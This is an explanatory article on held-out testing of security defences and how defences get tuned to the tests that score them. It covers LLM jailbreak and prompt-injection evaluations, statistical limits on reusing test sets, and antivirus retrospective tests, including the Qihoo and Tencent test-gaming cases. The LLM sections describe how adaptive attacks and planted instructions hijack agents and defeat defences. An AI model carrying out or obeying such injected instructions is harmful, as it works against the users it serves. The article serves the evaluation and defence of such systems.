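# Held-out tests in security evaluation, and how defences come to be tuned to the tests that measure them

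## What it means to hold something out in a security test

In security evaluation, a held-out test measures a defence on material that its builders could not see while they were building it. A defence is any measure meant to stop an attack from succeeding, such as extra training, a filter, an instruction placed in front of a model, or a restriction on what a system may do. Evaluators hold material back because a defence can score well for two reasons. It may really stop attacks, or its builders may have tuned it to the test by training, selecting or designing it around the same attacks used to score it. In the second case, the score overstates how well the defence works elsewhere.

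Antivirus programs and image classifiers had the problem long before chatbots did, but much of the recent work concerns two kinds of attack on language models. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer forbids. A prompt injection is instructions that someone plants in content a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from what its user asked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose wishes the attacker works against, the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Usage varies. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI calls a prompt injection "direct" when users themselves try to override higher-priority instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking. It calls one "indirect" when the instructions reach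 the model through a tool.

### How a defence gets its score

A security test needs attacks, scenarios to run them in, and a rule for deciding which attacks worked. For example, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests in AgentDojo, an open-source framework for agents. Agents are language models that act through tools such as email or a bank account. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task hidden in data the agent reads while doing the user's task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The evaluator runs many such pairs and reports the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. A defence that blocked everything would reach 0%, so the evaluator also needs to measure benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks the system completes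 when not under attack.

The rule for success is often a piece of software, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what those mistakes do to the score. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

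expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the true success rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of successes but also counts one failure in twenty as a success, the evaluator will report a rate of about 6.7%. Most of that figure comes from the miscounted failures.

The number of tries matters as much. A request that works once in a hundred tries looks nearly harmless if the evaluator tries it once. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published jailbreak comparison had 392 responses per request. Over that many independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A low success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), which introduces a benchmark that generates its own attacks, reports that the stock attack succeeded 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence in place, so any defence on that model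 will look highly effective against that attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that the researcher must first define by stating the distribution of goals, the conditions and the criterion for success. The 500 attacks in a test matter only as a sample for estimating how often attacks outside the test would succeed.

### Three ways of tuning to the test

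Once a filter's builders have seen the list of test attacks, its score on that list is no longer a reliable guide to how well it will stop other attacks. A filter that has memorised 500 attacks will get the same score on them as one that recognises what the attacks have in common.

A defence becomes tuned to a test most directly when it is trained on the test's attacks. This can happen by accident, because public attack collections circulate widely and copies can end up in training data, which is called contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts that the researchers wrote themselves. Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Contamination would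 explain the drop, but the new prompts may also just be harder, because they wrap the request in a professional context while the public prompts are openly harmful.

Builders can also keep a test out of training but still use its scores to choose among versions of a defence. A team that tries thirty settings and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate has used the test as a development set, and some of that setting's lead over the others is luck. A separate statistical literature studies how quickly a test set becomes unreliable when it is reused this way.

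A defence can also be designed around the test's quirks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that the prompts in one released set of jailbreaks share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. A rule that blocked that request would stop nearly the whole set and almost nothing else. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests. The test apparatus can have quirks too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on which text filled an internal slot during scoring. The attack, prompts, defence and judge stayed the same, so a stronger attack would not have exposed the problem.

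### What an evaluator can hold out

Evaluators can withhold any of six things from a defence's builders, listed here from the weakest test to the strongest: fresh samples from a source the builders already know, a whole dataset, data from a later date, an attack family, a scenario, or the attacker.

Fresh samples protect against memorising individual items and little more. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-5.2, reports that the model's fast version resisted 99.7% of prompt injections in simulated email connectors, compared with 57.5% for its predecessor. It adds that the test data are splits of the training data and so do not show how the model would handle new attacks.

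Withholding a whole dataset from training prevents a defence from learning that dataset's formatting, common topics and its compilers' phrasing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on a pool of public datasets and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.997 on new samples from datasets used in training, but 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset in turn. A test can also hold out later data. If the builders froze the defence in March, attacks that first appeared in June cannot have leaked into it, though they may still closely resemble older ones because attackers reuse what works.

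An attack family is a group of attacks that share a mechanism, such as role-play prompts. Evaluators usually withhold one family from training and from the choice of settings, test on it, and then repeat with the next. Performance does not always drop on the withheld family. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions was tested this way on four families and caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families pursue the same goal, though, so each withheld family may still resemble the ones used in training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) offers stronger evidence that a defence can work on unseen attacks. Its jailbreak defence rejected 96.58% of attacks after training on three kinds of harmful example, and 96.44% after training only on plainly worded harmful requests, with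 no jailbreak templates or optimised strings.

How well other defences perform depends heavily on the attack family. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured several safeguards against a genetic search, which develops better prompts from earlier ones, and against attacks that a language model wrote. A guard model let through 3% of the genetic attacks and about 19% of the language model's. An instruction that primes the target model to refuse let through 75% of the genetic attacks and 7% of the language model's. The genetic search had a median of 720 candidate evaluations per goal and the language model only 24, so these results are not a fair comparison of the two attacks. But the number of evaluations cannot explain the guard model's result, because the attack with a thirtieth of the evaluations got through about six times as often.

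A new scenario changes the task, the tools, the documents or the attacker's goal. The order above is only a rule of thumb, because a test can be strict in one respect and lax in another. *GPT-Red* (2026) presents an automated attacker that OpenAI trained against a range of defending models and then used to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, the resulting model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in held-out environments. Because the environments were new but the attacker was the one used in training, this is decent evidence that the robustness carries over to new settings, but weak evidence about attackers that use different methods.

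Independent attackers are therefore valuable, because they bring their own methods and have no stake in the result. Dziemian (2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models through planted instructions. At least some attempts succeeded against each model. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, favours such competitions because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences.

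### Held-out defences

Attacks can be tuned to a test too. A researcher who spends a month breaking one filter may have found a general weakness or an oddity of that filter, and the success rate against that filter is not enough to tell which. The researcher can test this by trying the attack, unchanged, on defences it was not developed on. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack "direct" if the attacker developed it on the target system and a "transfer" attack if the attacker developed it on another system. High success in transfer suggests a weakness that many defences share.

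Tasks should be held out too. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, they used a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks to develop the attacks and measured success on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. It also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so its success did not depend only on the quirks of a few tasks. OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on unfamiliar targets, including an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. The attacker achieved all three of its goals, but it had first practised on a close simulation of the machine, so this was a weak test of transfer.

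### Why an attacker is not a sample

In ordinary prediction, the test inputs come from a population. A program that reads handwritten postcodes will meet sloppy handwriting, but nobody studies the program to write a seven it will misread. In security, an attacker chooses the input after seeing the defence, or at least how it responds.

The average-case success rate is the probability that an attack drawn from a given distribution succeeds. The worst-case rate is the success rate of the best attack that anyone could produce within the stated limits of access and effort. The worst-case rate is never lower than the average, so a held-out result gives a lower bound on it but no upper bound. A defence can stop 999 of every 1,000 attacks in a collection and still fail every time against an attacker who works out what the successful ones have in common.

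Most published tests use a static attack set, a list of attacks written before the test that stays the same whatever the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that the headline figures for its class of agent defences mostly rest on attacks older than the defences. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker develops against the particular defence under test, using feedback or knowledge of its design. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an adaptive search. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that some defences with low static rates let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. However, the static figure covers 420 cases and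 the adaptive one a subset of 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable, so some of that gap may come from the choice of cases.

Defensive claims also need more proof than attack claims. According to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), they are "implicitly universal", whereas an attack claim needs only one instance. Even an adaptive test doesn't measure the worst case, because it finds only the best attack that its attackers came up with. In a few cases, the adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* did worse than the static ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can fail to break a defence but cannot prove it robust. They still grant that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and for that purpose an average-case number is the right one.

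Developers now publish results on known attacks alongside results against attackers who adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update to that model's safety document, reports a perfect score of 1.000 on "known" prompt injections in connectors. For jailbreaks, it reports a worst-case figure against attackers who probe and adapt over a conversation, which is more informative than the 1.000 even though the document calls those results directional.

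### An invented example

In a made-up example, a company builds a filter against jailbreaks and trains it on role-play prompts, in which the user asks the model to play a character who would comply. Evaluators run three tests of 500 attempts each.

The filter lets through 10 (2%) of the fresh role-play prompts from the collection that supplied the training data. Sampling error alone gives that rate a range of roughly 1% to 4%. A reader can conclude that the filter stops about 98% of role-play prompts like those in the collection, but not that it stops 98% of all jailbreaks.

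Of 500 requests from a family the builders never saw, say translations into a rare language, 200 (40%) get through. That is far above the 2% rate for role-play, but the filter still stops more than half of them, so it may have learned something beyond role-play. Another unseen family might come in at 5% or at 90%, so it would be an overstatement to say that 40% of unseen attacks get through. The 40% figure is still useful for planning. If nine in ten real attempts were role-play and the rest were translations, about 5.8% of all attempts would pass the filter, for as long as attackers kept to that mix.

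Suppose a specialist then spends a week attacking the filter, sees its verdict on every attempt, and gets 475 of 500 adapted attacks (95%) through. This result supports the claim that someone with that access and that much time can get past the filter almost at will. It does not show that 95% of attacks in daily use succeed, since many people will paste in old prompts, or that every prompt that gets through produces a harmful answer, since the model behind the filter may refuse. If the specialist had managed only 3%, the result would show only that this person, with that access, got few attacks through in a week, so the published result should state both the access and the time.

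## Reusing one test set: ImageNet, Kaggle and the theory

The 500 translated requests in that example were a fair test of the filter the first time the company ran them. If the company adjusts the filter based on the result and runs the same 500 again, they become a development set, and after fifty rounds nobody can tell from the score alone how much of the improvement is real. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping a test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Most people don't do this, and statisticians have worked out how misleading the scores can become as a result.

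### How far luck can move a score

Take one defence that its builders fixed before the test. Let p be its true attack success rate over the population that supplied the attacks, and p̂ its rate on n attacks drawn independently from that population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a large gap between them:

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to d and solving for ε shows that, with confidence 1 − d, the error is at most √(ln(2/d) / (2n)). For 500 attacks and 95% confidence, this bound is about 6 percentage points.

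Now suppose the builders have k defences and want the best one. All k scores have to be accurate at once, because an error in any of them could decide the choice. The chance that at least one score is badly off is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is called the union bound. So d has to cover k possible failures:

error ≤ √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

With 200 defences and 500 attacks, this gives about 9.5 points. Because k is inside a logarithm, a million defences would raise it only to about 13.

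The bound is a worst case, but selecting the best of many variants can distort a score substantially without reaching it. If 200 variants of a filter all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and each is tested on 100 attacks, a typical variant lets through ten. The best typically lets through about three, because each variant has a 0.8% chance of doing that well or better, and 200 independent tries produce at least one such result about four times in five. The builders will report 3%, and a fresh set of attacks will show about 10%. With 500 attacks in the test, the best variant would show about 6.5%, which is still too low. If the variants are near copies that fail on the same attacks, they amount to fewer than 200 independent tries, and the best score will be closer to 10%.

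### Why feedback is worse than a long list

The bound for k candidates holds only if the builders settled on all k before seeing any score, but they usually look at the results before deciding what to build next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition leaderboard that exploits this. A participant who knows nothing about the problem submits k random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that scored better than half, and submits their majority vote. The kept lists did slightly better than half by luck, and the vote combines their small advantages into a larger one. The apparent gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), while the participant's accuracy on new questions stays at 50%.

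This is because the final vote depends on k decisions to keep or discard, so it could have been any of 2ᵏ different votes rather than one of k candidates fixed in advance. Replacing k with 2ᵏ in the union bound raises the error bound for 200 tries on 500 items from 9.5 points to 38.

An honest analyst can do the same thing by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 random variables and random labels, so no classifier can truly beat 50% accuracy. The analyst keeps the variables that correlate with the label in the same direction on both the training set and the holdout set, which looks like a sensible precaution. A classifier built from 500 of them then appears to be more than 63% accurate on that same holdout set. A security team makes this mistake when it tries out detection rules on its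 test attacks, keeps the ones that work and then scores the combination on the same attacks.

### Two ways to ration the feedback

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout, which they call Thresholdout. The builders can do whatever they like with the training data but can reach the holdout data only through a program. For each defence they want to check, the program does the following:

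1. It computes the defence's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with some random noise added, it returns the training score. The builders learn only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

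In the simulation above, this prevented the false 63%, but it gives the builders less precise answers and a limited number of corrections, and it needs a lot of data. In theory, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of checks that expose overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In practice, the constants in the published theorem make the required set large. For 200 checks, a 10-point tolerance, 95% confidence and a budget of one correction, it is about 1.5 million examples, more than five times the number of attempts in the prompt-injection competition described earlier. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use and used looser ones in their own experiment, but the guarantee doesn't cover the looser settings.

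Blum and Hardt's Ladder relies on the fact that a leaderboard only has to show the best score so far. The organiser chooses a step size, say 2 points, and the board changes only when a new score improves on the best by at least that much. If the best published attack success rate is 10%, a defence that scores 9% leaves the board at 10%, while one that scores 6% changes it to 6%. Someone who submits random variations therefore learns almost nothing from most of them. Because a rate can fall by 2 points at most fifty times, there are few enough possible histories of feedback for a union bound to cover them all.

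Blum and Hardt ran their majority-vote attack against a leaderboard based on 4,000 hidden labels. The attack strongly biased the scores under the ordinary rules of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, but moved the Ladder's scores only slightly. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition through the Ladder and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, though little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

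The main drawback of the Ladder is that builders get no score for a defence that fails to beat the record, and a small but real improvement looks the same as none. Participants can also get round it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set then has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. The worst-case guarantee is also weak on small tests. Its error shrinks with the cube root of n, while the error for a fixed list shrinks faster, with the square root. For 200 submissions on 500 attacks, the published bound allows an error of more than 40 points at 95% confidence, whatever the step size.

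### What years of reuse did to ImageNet and Kaggle

If the worst case were typical, benchmarks reused for a decade should have been close to worthless by the late 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was the standard test for image classifiers, and the smaller CIFAR-10. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions, and ended up with 10,000 new images.

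Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. If researchers had been fitting the old images, as the theory predicts, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. Instead, the ImageNet model with the best original score lost 10.7 points (from 82.9% to 72.2%), while AlexNet, a much earlier network, lost 12.5 (from 56.5% to 44.0%). Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

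Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They had recorded how often workers picked each photograph as an example of its class, and they built three versions of the new test, all with correctly labelled images from the same pool. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version that matched the original's selection rates, fell by 3.2 on a version limited to photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and rose by 2.1 on a version made of the most popular photographs. An evaluator who rebuilds a test therefore can't attribute a drop in score to tuning unless the new test is as difficult as the old one. Recht and colleagues concede that they can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

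Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison. Organisers divide the hidden data in two, using one part for a public ranking throughout the competition and the other only once, for the final ranking. When they split a single pool at random, the two parts are equally hard on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

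The difficulty problem also arises with language models, because their training data may include the test questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a rebuilt version of a popular set of school mathematics problems, matched to the original in difficulty. Because of this match, a model that does worse on the new problems is more likely to have memorised the old ones than to have met harder ones.

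Newer work mostly supports the finding that choosing settings on the test set does limited harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 settings and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set gave a real advantage, but in 20 of the 24 pairings of model type and benchmark in their main results, it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was zero in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of the searches it examined, but did find it in the rest.

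There are several explanations for why reuse did so little harm, and Recht and colleagues found little reason to prefer one. Researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it, by reacting only to clear improvements over the previous best. Image classifiers also tend to make the same mistakes, so thousands of submissions may amount to far fewer separate tries. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a test with many possible answers per question is harder to exploit through its scores.

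### Why attack sets are less forgiving

None of these studies measured a reused set of attacks, so the reassurance carries over to security only by analogy. The analogy is weak.

First, attack sets are small, which makes the bound wider. For 200 fixed candidates, the bound is 9.5 points on 500 attacks, compared with about 2 points on 10,000 images. On 40 cases, as in one of the adaptive tests in the previous section, it is about 21 points even for a single defence.

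The formula also assumes independent draws, but attacks resemble one another. Suppose 500 attacks consist of 25 templates in 20 wordings each, and each template works either in every wording or in none. The test then has only 25 independent data points, and the error for a single defence can reach 27 percentage points. By reducing the amount of independent data, this similarity makes reuse more dangerous, whereas similarity between image classifiers made it safer because fewer effectively different classifiers were being tried. Security tests also lack most of the protection that ImageNet gets from having 1,000 classes, because an attack usually either works or fails.

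Security teams also track several metrics (the attack success rate for each attack family, the benign utility and the false positive rate), and a defence can set a record on any mixture of them. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this undermines the Ladder explanation. With a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for safe reuse grows in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is around log k, it must grow in proportion to √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

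Allouah and Duchi tested the danger on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attack submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95.2% of trials. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 48.5% of trials. The attack was deliberate, and they leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development, but many security reports do break down their results by task.

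The most serious difference is that builders of defences can train on the attacks used to test them. When Fregonara and colleagues trained their models directly on the test data as a check, the models scored between 98.9% and 100%, so the modest effect of choosing settings on a test set can't be used to estimate the effect of training on it. Security teams are expected to add newly published attacks to their training data, whereas a vision researcher who trained on ImageNet's test images would be cheating. The more thoroughly a team does this, the less its defence's score on published attacks indicates how the defence will perform against new ones.

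Builders can also inherit contamination from the model they start with. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 public benchmarks, some base models (the raw models that developers later train into assistants) can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for those questions changed the models' ranking, whereas the ranking on ImageNet had held up. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions secret while publishing how the test works.

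So the ImageNet and Kaggle results are probably somewhat reassuring for a team choosing among a few settings of one filter on a large and varied set of attacks, but not for a team whose defence was trained on attacks. That team needs a new set that matches the old one in difficulty, which the guard-model comparison in the previous section may have lacked. An evaluator can check the match by running both sets on reference systems that nobody could have tuned to either, such as an undefended model and several defences frozen before the old set came out. If the old and new attacks both succeed 60% of the time on the reference systems, but 5% and 30% of the time on the defence under test, tuning is the likely cause of the gap. If the new attacks instead succeed 85% of the time on the reference systems, their greater difficulty may explain much of it. Using several reference systems is worthwhile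 because accuracy fell by almost 12 points for Recht and colleagues even though they had matched their photographs closely on selection rate.

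## Antivirus products tested on malware that appeared later

Criminals release new malware every day, so antivirus testing laboratories have a steady supply of new test material. In a retrospective test, a laboratory freezes a product on a given date and scores it on malware first seen after that date.

### Freezing a product and waiting

Antivirus software recognises much malware by its signature, a pattern the manufacturer has extracted from a sample. A test on known samples therefore mostly measures how quickly and thoroughly manufacturers collect them. That matters to customers, but it shows little about how a product handles malware its manufacturer has never seen. Against new malware, the product has to rely on heuristics, which are general rules about what malicious code looks like, or on a behaviour blocker, which watches a program run and stops it if it does something suspicious.

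AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*, a list of the Austrian laboratory's retrospective tests, runs from 2009 to 2015. In the last of them, *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), the laboratory did the following:

1. It froze 12 products with the updates they had on 3 March 2015.
2. It gathered 1,463 malware samples that first appeared shortly after that date and had already spread widely.
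3. It scanned the samples with each product, without an internet connection.
4. It ran every sample that the scan missed, to see whether the behaviour blocker would stop it. A warning about part of the damage didn't count as a block, and a product that left the decision to the user got half credit.

These are the results for six of the products:

| Product | Protection rate on new malware | False alarms |
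|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 99% | 9 |
| Kaspersky | 92% | 9 |
| ESET | 86% | 1 |
| Avast | 67% | 77 |
| Fortinet | 51% | 6 |
| ThreatTrack | 47% | 50 |

False alarms, measured in a companion test on harmless files, also affect a product's award. Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009) reported that Avira led one round's detection table by some margin, but AV-Comparatives marked it down for false alarms. Scores also depend on the half credit a product gets for asking the user about a sample. In 2015, Emsisoft's product blocked 777 samples on its own and asked the user about another 667. It scored 76%, but would have scored 53% with no credit for asking and 99% with full credit.

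The laboratory tested the products offline because manufacturers would have added most of the samples to their online blacklists before the test ended. Some critics object that this ignores protection that customers have. AV-Comparatives calls the objection a "marketing excuse", since online services mostly list known malware and many companies block connections to them. The offline figures may still understate how well a connected home user is protected, and the laboratory refers readers to its other tests for a measure of that protection.

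Most antivirus products scored similarly on known malware, but their scores varied widely on malware that appeared later. In AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test March 2014* (2014), 21 of the 22 ranked products detected at least 97.5% of 125,977 samples from the preceding weeks and months. In *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), which used 1,200 samples that appeared after 7 March, scores ranged from 57% to 98%. Fortinet scored higher than ESET on the known samples (99.6% to 98.8%) but lower on the new ones (66% to 90%). The products were online for the first test and offline for the second, so Fortinet may have scored lower because it lost access to its online services rather than because it failed to generalise.

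Much new malware consists of variants of older programs, so a heuristic may already detect it. For the 2014 test, AV-Comparatives kept only one sample per variant so that manufacturers could check the results in time. This also stopped a single much-copied program from dominating the score.

Even so, using a date has an advantage over most ways of holding material back, because nobody has to keep a secret, as they do with a private test set. Even if manufacturers know the method and the freezing date, they cannot obtain the samples in advance. This protection lasts only one round, because once the samples are in circulation, manufacturers will update their products to detect them, and the laboratory has to collect new ones.

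### The product in the test and the product on sale

The freeze is only useful if the laboratory freezes the product that customers run. In the spring of 2015, AV-Comparatives and two other laboratories, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in Britain, found that Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, had been sending them a different product from the one its customers ran.

Qihoo's product had four engines for detecting malicious files. According to the laboratories' joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, every version submitted for testing had an engine from the Romanian company Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. As far as the laboratories could determine, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. They said all their test data indicated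 that those settings gave "a considerably lower level of protection" and more false alarms. Most tests require the default settings because most users never change them. A tester who downloaded a copy from Qihoo might still have missed the difference, because some versions on apparently public parts of its websites also had the test settings.

The laboratories revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo's products that year. They reported that Qihoo had admitted adjusting some settings for the tests, such as sending online lookups to servers nearer the laboratories. After several requests, Qihoo also confirmed that the engine settings in the tested products differed from its users' defaults.

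In its public reply, Qihoo 360 said that it had "explicitly declared" the configuration when it submitted the product and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said it had turned off the outside engine for the public because most of its users had less powerful computers, and that users were free to turn it on. It also said that nobody had claimed the product protected users less well than it had in the tests, but the laboratories had made that claim about the default settings. Qihoo then withdrew from the three laboratories' tests. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported its argument that AV-Comparatives' methods mostly reflected the habits of Western internet users.

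The two sides disagree about how much Qihoo disclosed. AV-Comparatives had noted in March 2014 that Qihoo's English and Chinese versions were completely different products with different engines, so the laboratory knew of some differences between markets. But telling the laboratory doesn't inform customers who see only the award. Qihoo's explanation also weakens its case, because if most users' computers couldn't comfortably run the Bitdefender engine, most users weren't getting the protection that earned the score.

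AV-TEST later measured how much the settings could affect a product's score. Its results page, *Qihoo 360*, shows that in October 2017 one version of the company's Total Security scored 1 point out of 6 for protection on the default engine and 4 points with the Avira and Bitdefender engines. On the default engine, the product detected 67.3% of widespread malware in September and 75.3% in October, against an industry average of 98.5%, according to AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2017). The gap may have been much smaller in 2015, since the same results page gives 5.5 points to a Qihoo product labelled "QVM" in December 2014.

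Qihoo had responded to the investigation by accusing two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent. The laboratories found flags in both companies' products that were marked with the names of test laboratories, but no evidence that the flags gave either company a significant advantage. Within days, they caught Tencent gaming a different test, which measured how much an antivirus product slows a computer down. AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews that Tencent's product recognised the programs used in the test by file name and skipped them (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*). The list of names grew from month to month to match the next test. When the laboratory renamed the programs, the product's performance dropped significantly. Renaming a file does not change the amount of work for a scanner that ignores file names, so the renamed programs served as a held-out test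 that took very little effort to make.

Tencent seems to have learned what was in the tests from data its software sent back during testing. One of the testers told The Register (2015) that it was hard to keep anything secret because the software sent Tencent so much data from users' machines. A laboratory that tests a product connected to the internet may therefore reveal its test to the manufacturer, which is another reason to run retrospective tests offline.

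A retrospective test would not have exposed Qihoo, because it would have accurately measured the Bitdefender engine in the version Qihoo submitted. A score applies only to the version and settings that produced it, so the tested version has to be the shipped version, and a published result has to identify it.

### Malware classifiers and the order of time

Researchers who train malware classifiers usually work from archives, so they can train on samples newer than the ones they test on. This can't happen when a laboratory tests a frozen product on malware that appeared later. Published classifiers for Android malware had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the classifier flags). In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue that two biases inflate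 such scores, including those in their own earlier work.

Temporal bias arises when a classifier learns from malware that appeared after the apps it is tested on. Ten-fold cross-validation, a standard method, causes this when the apps span several years, because researchers shuffle the collection, divide it into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of close variants, so training on a single later variant may help the classifier recognise many earlier ones. Temporal bias also arises when the harmless apps and the malware come from different years. The classifier can then score well by recognising an app's age, for example from its use of functions that Android added later.

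The second, spatial bias, is an unrealistic share of malware in the test. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it flags 90 of them and 45 harmless apps, for an F1 of 0.77. If 900 are malware, it flags 810 of them and 5 harmless apps, and its F1 rises to 0.94 although the classifier is the same.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints on a fair split:

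1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. In each test period, the harmless apps and the malware must come from the same dates. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share that users meet. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and they settled on 10%.

They also introduced a measure called area under time (AUT), which summarises how a classifier holds up as its training data age. The researcher computes a score f, such as F1, separately for each of N months and averages it along the curve:

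AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(xₖ) is the score in month k. A classifier that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in successive months has the same AUT, 0.7, as one that scores 0.7 every month. Readers therefore need the monthly scores to see how fast a classifier's performance declines.

For their experiment, Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on shuffled data and then in time order, training on 2014 and testing on the next two years. The F1 scores below come from runs with the same share of malware in training and testing:

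| Split | Share of malware | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When 90% of the test apps are malware, putting the apps in time order seems to lower the F1 score very little. But a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test, so a high F1 there is weak evidence that a classifier can tell malware from other apps. MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware.

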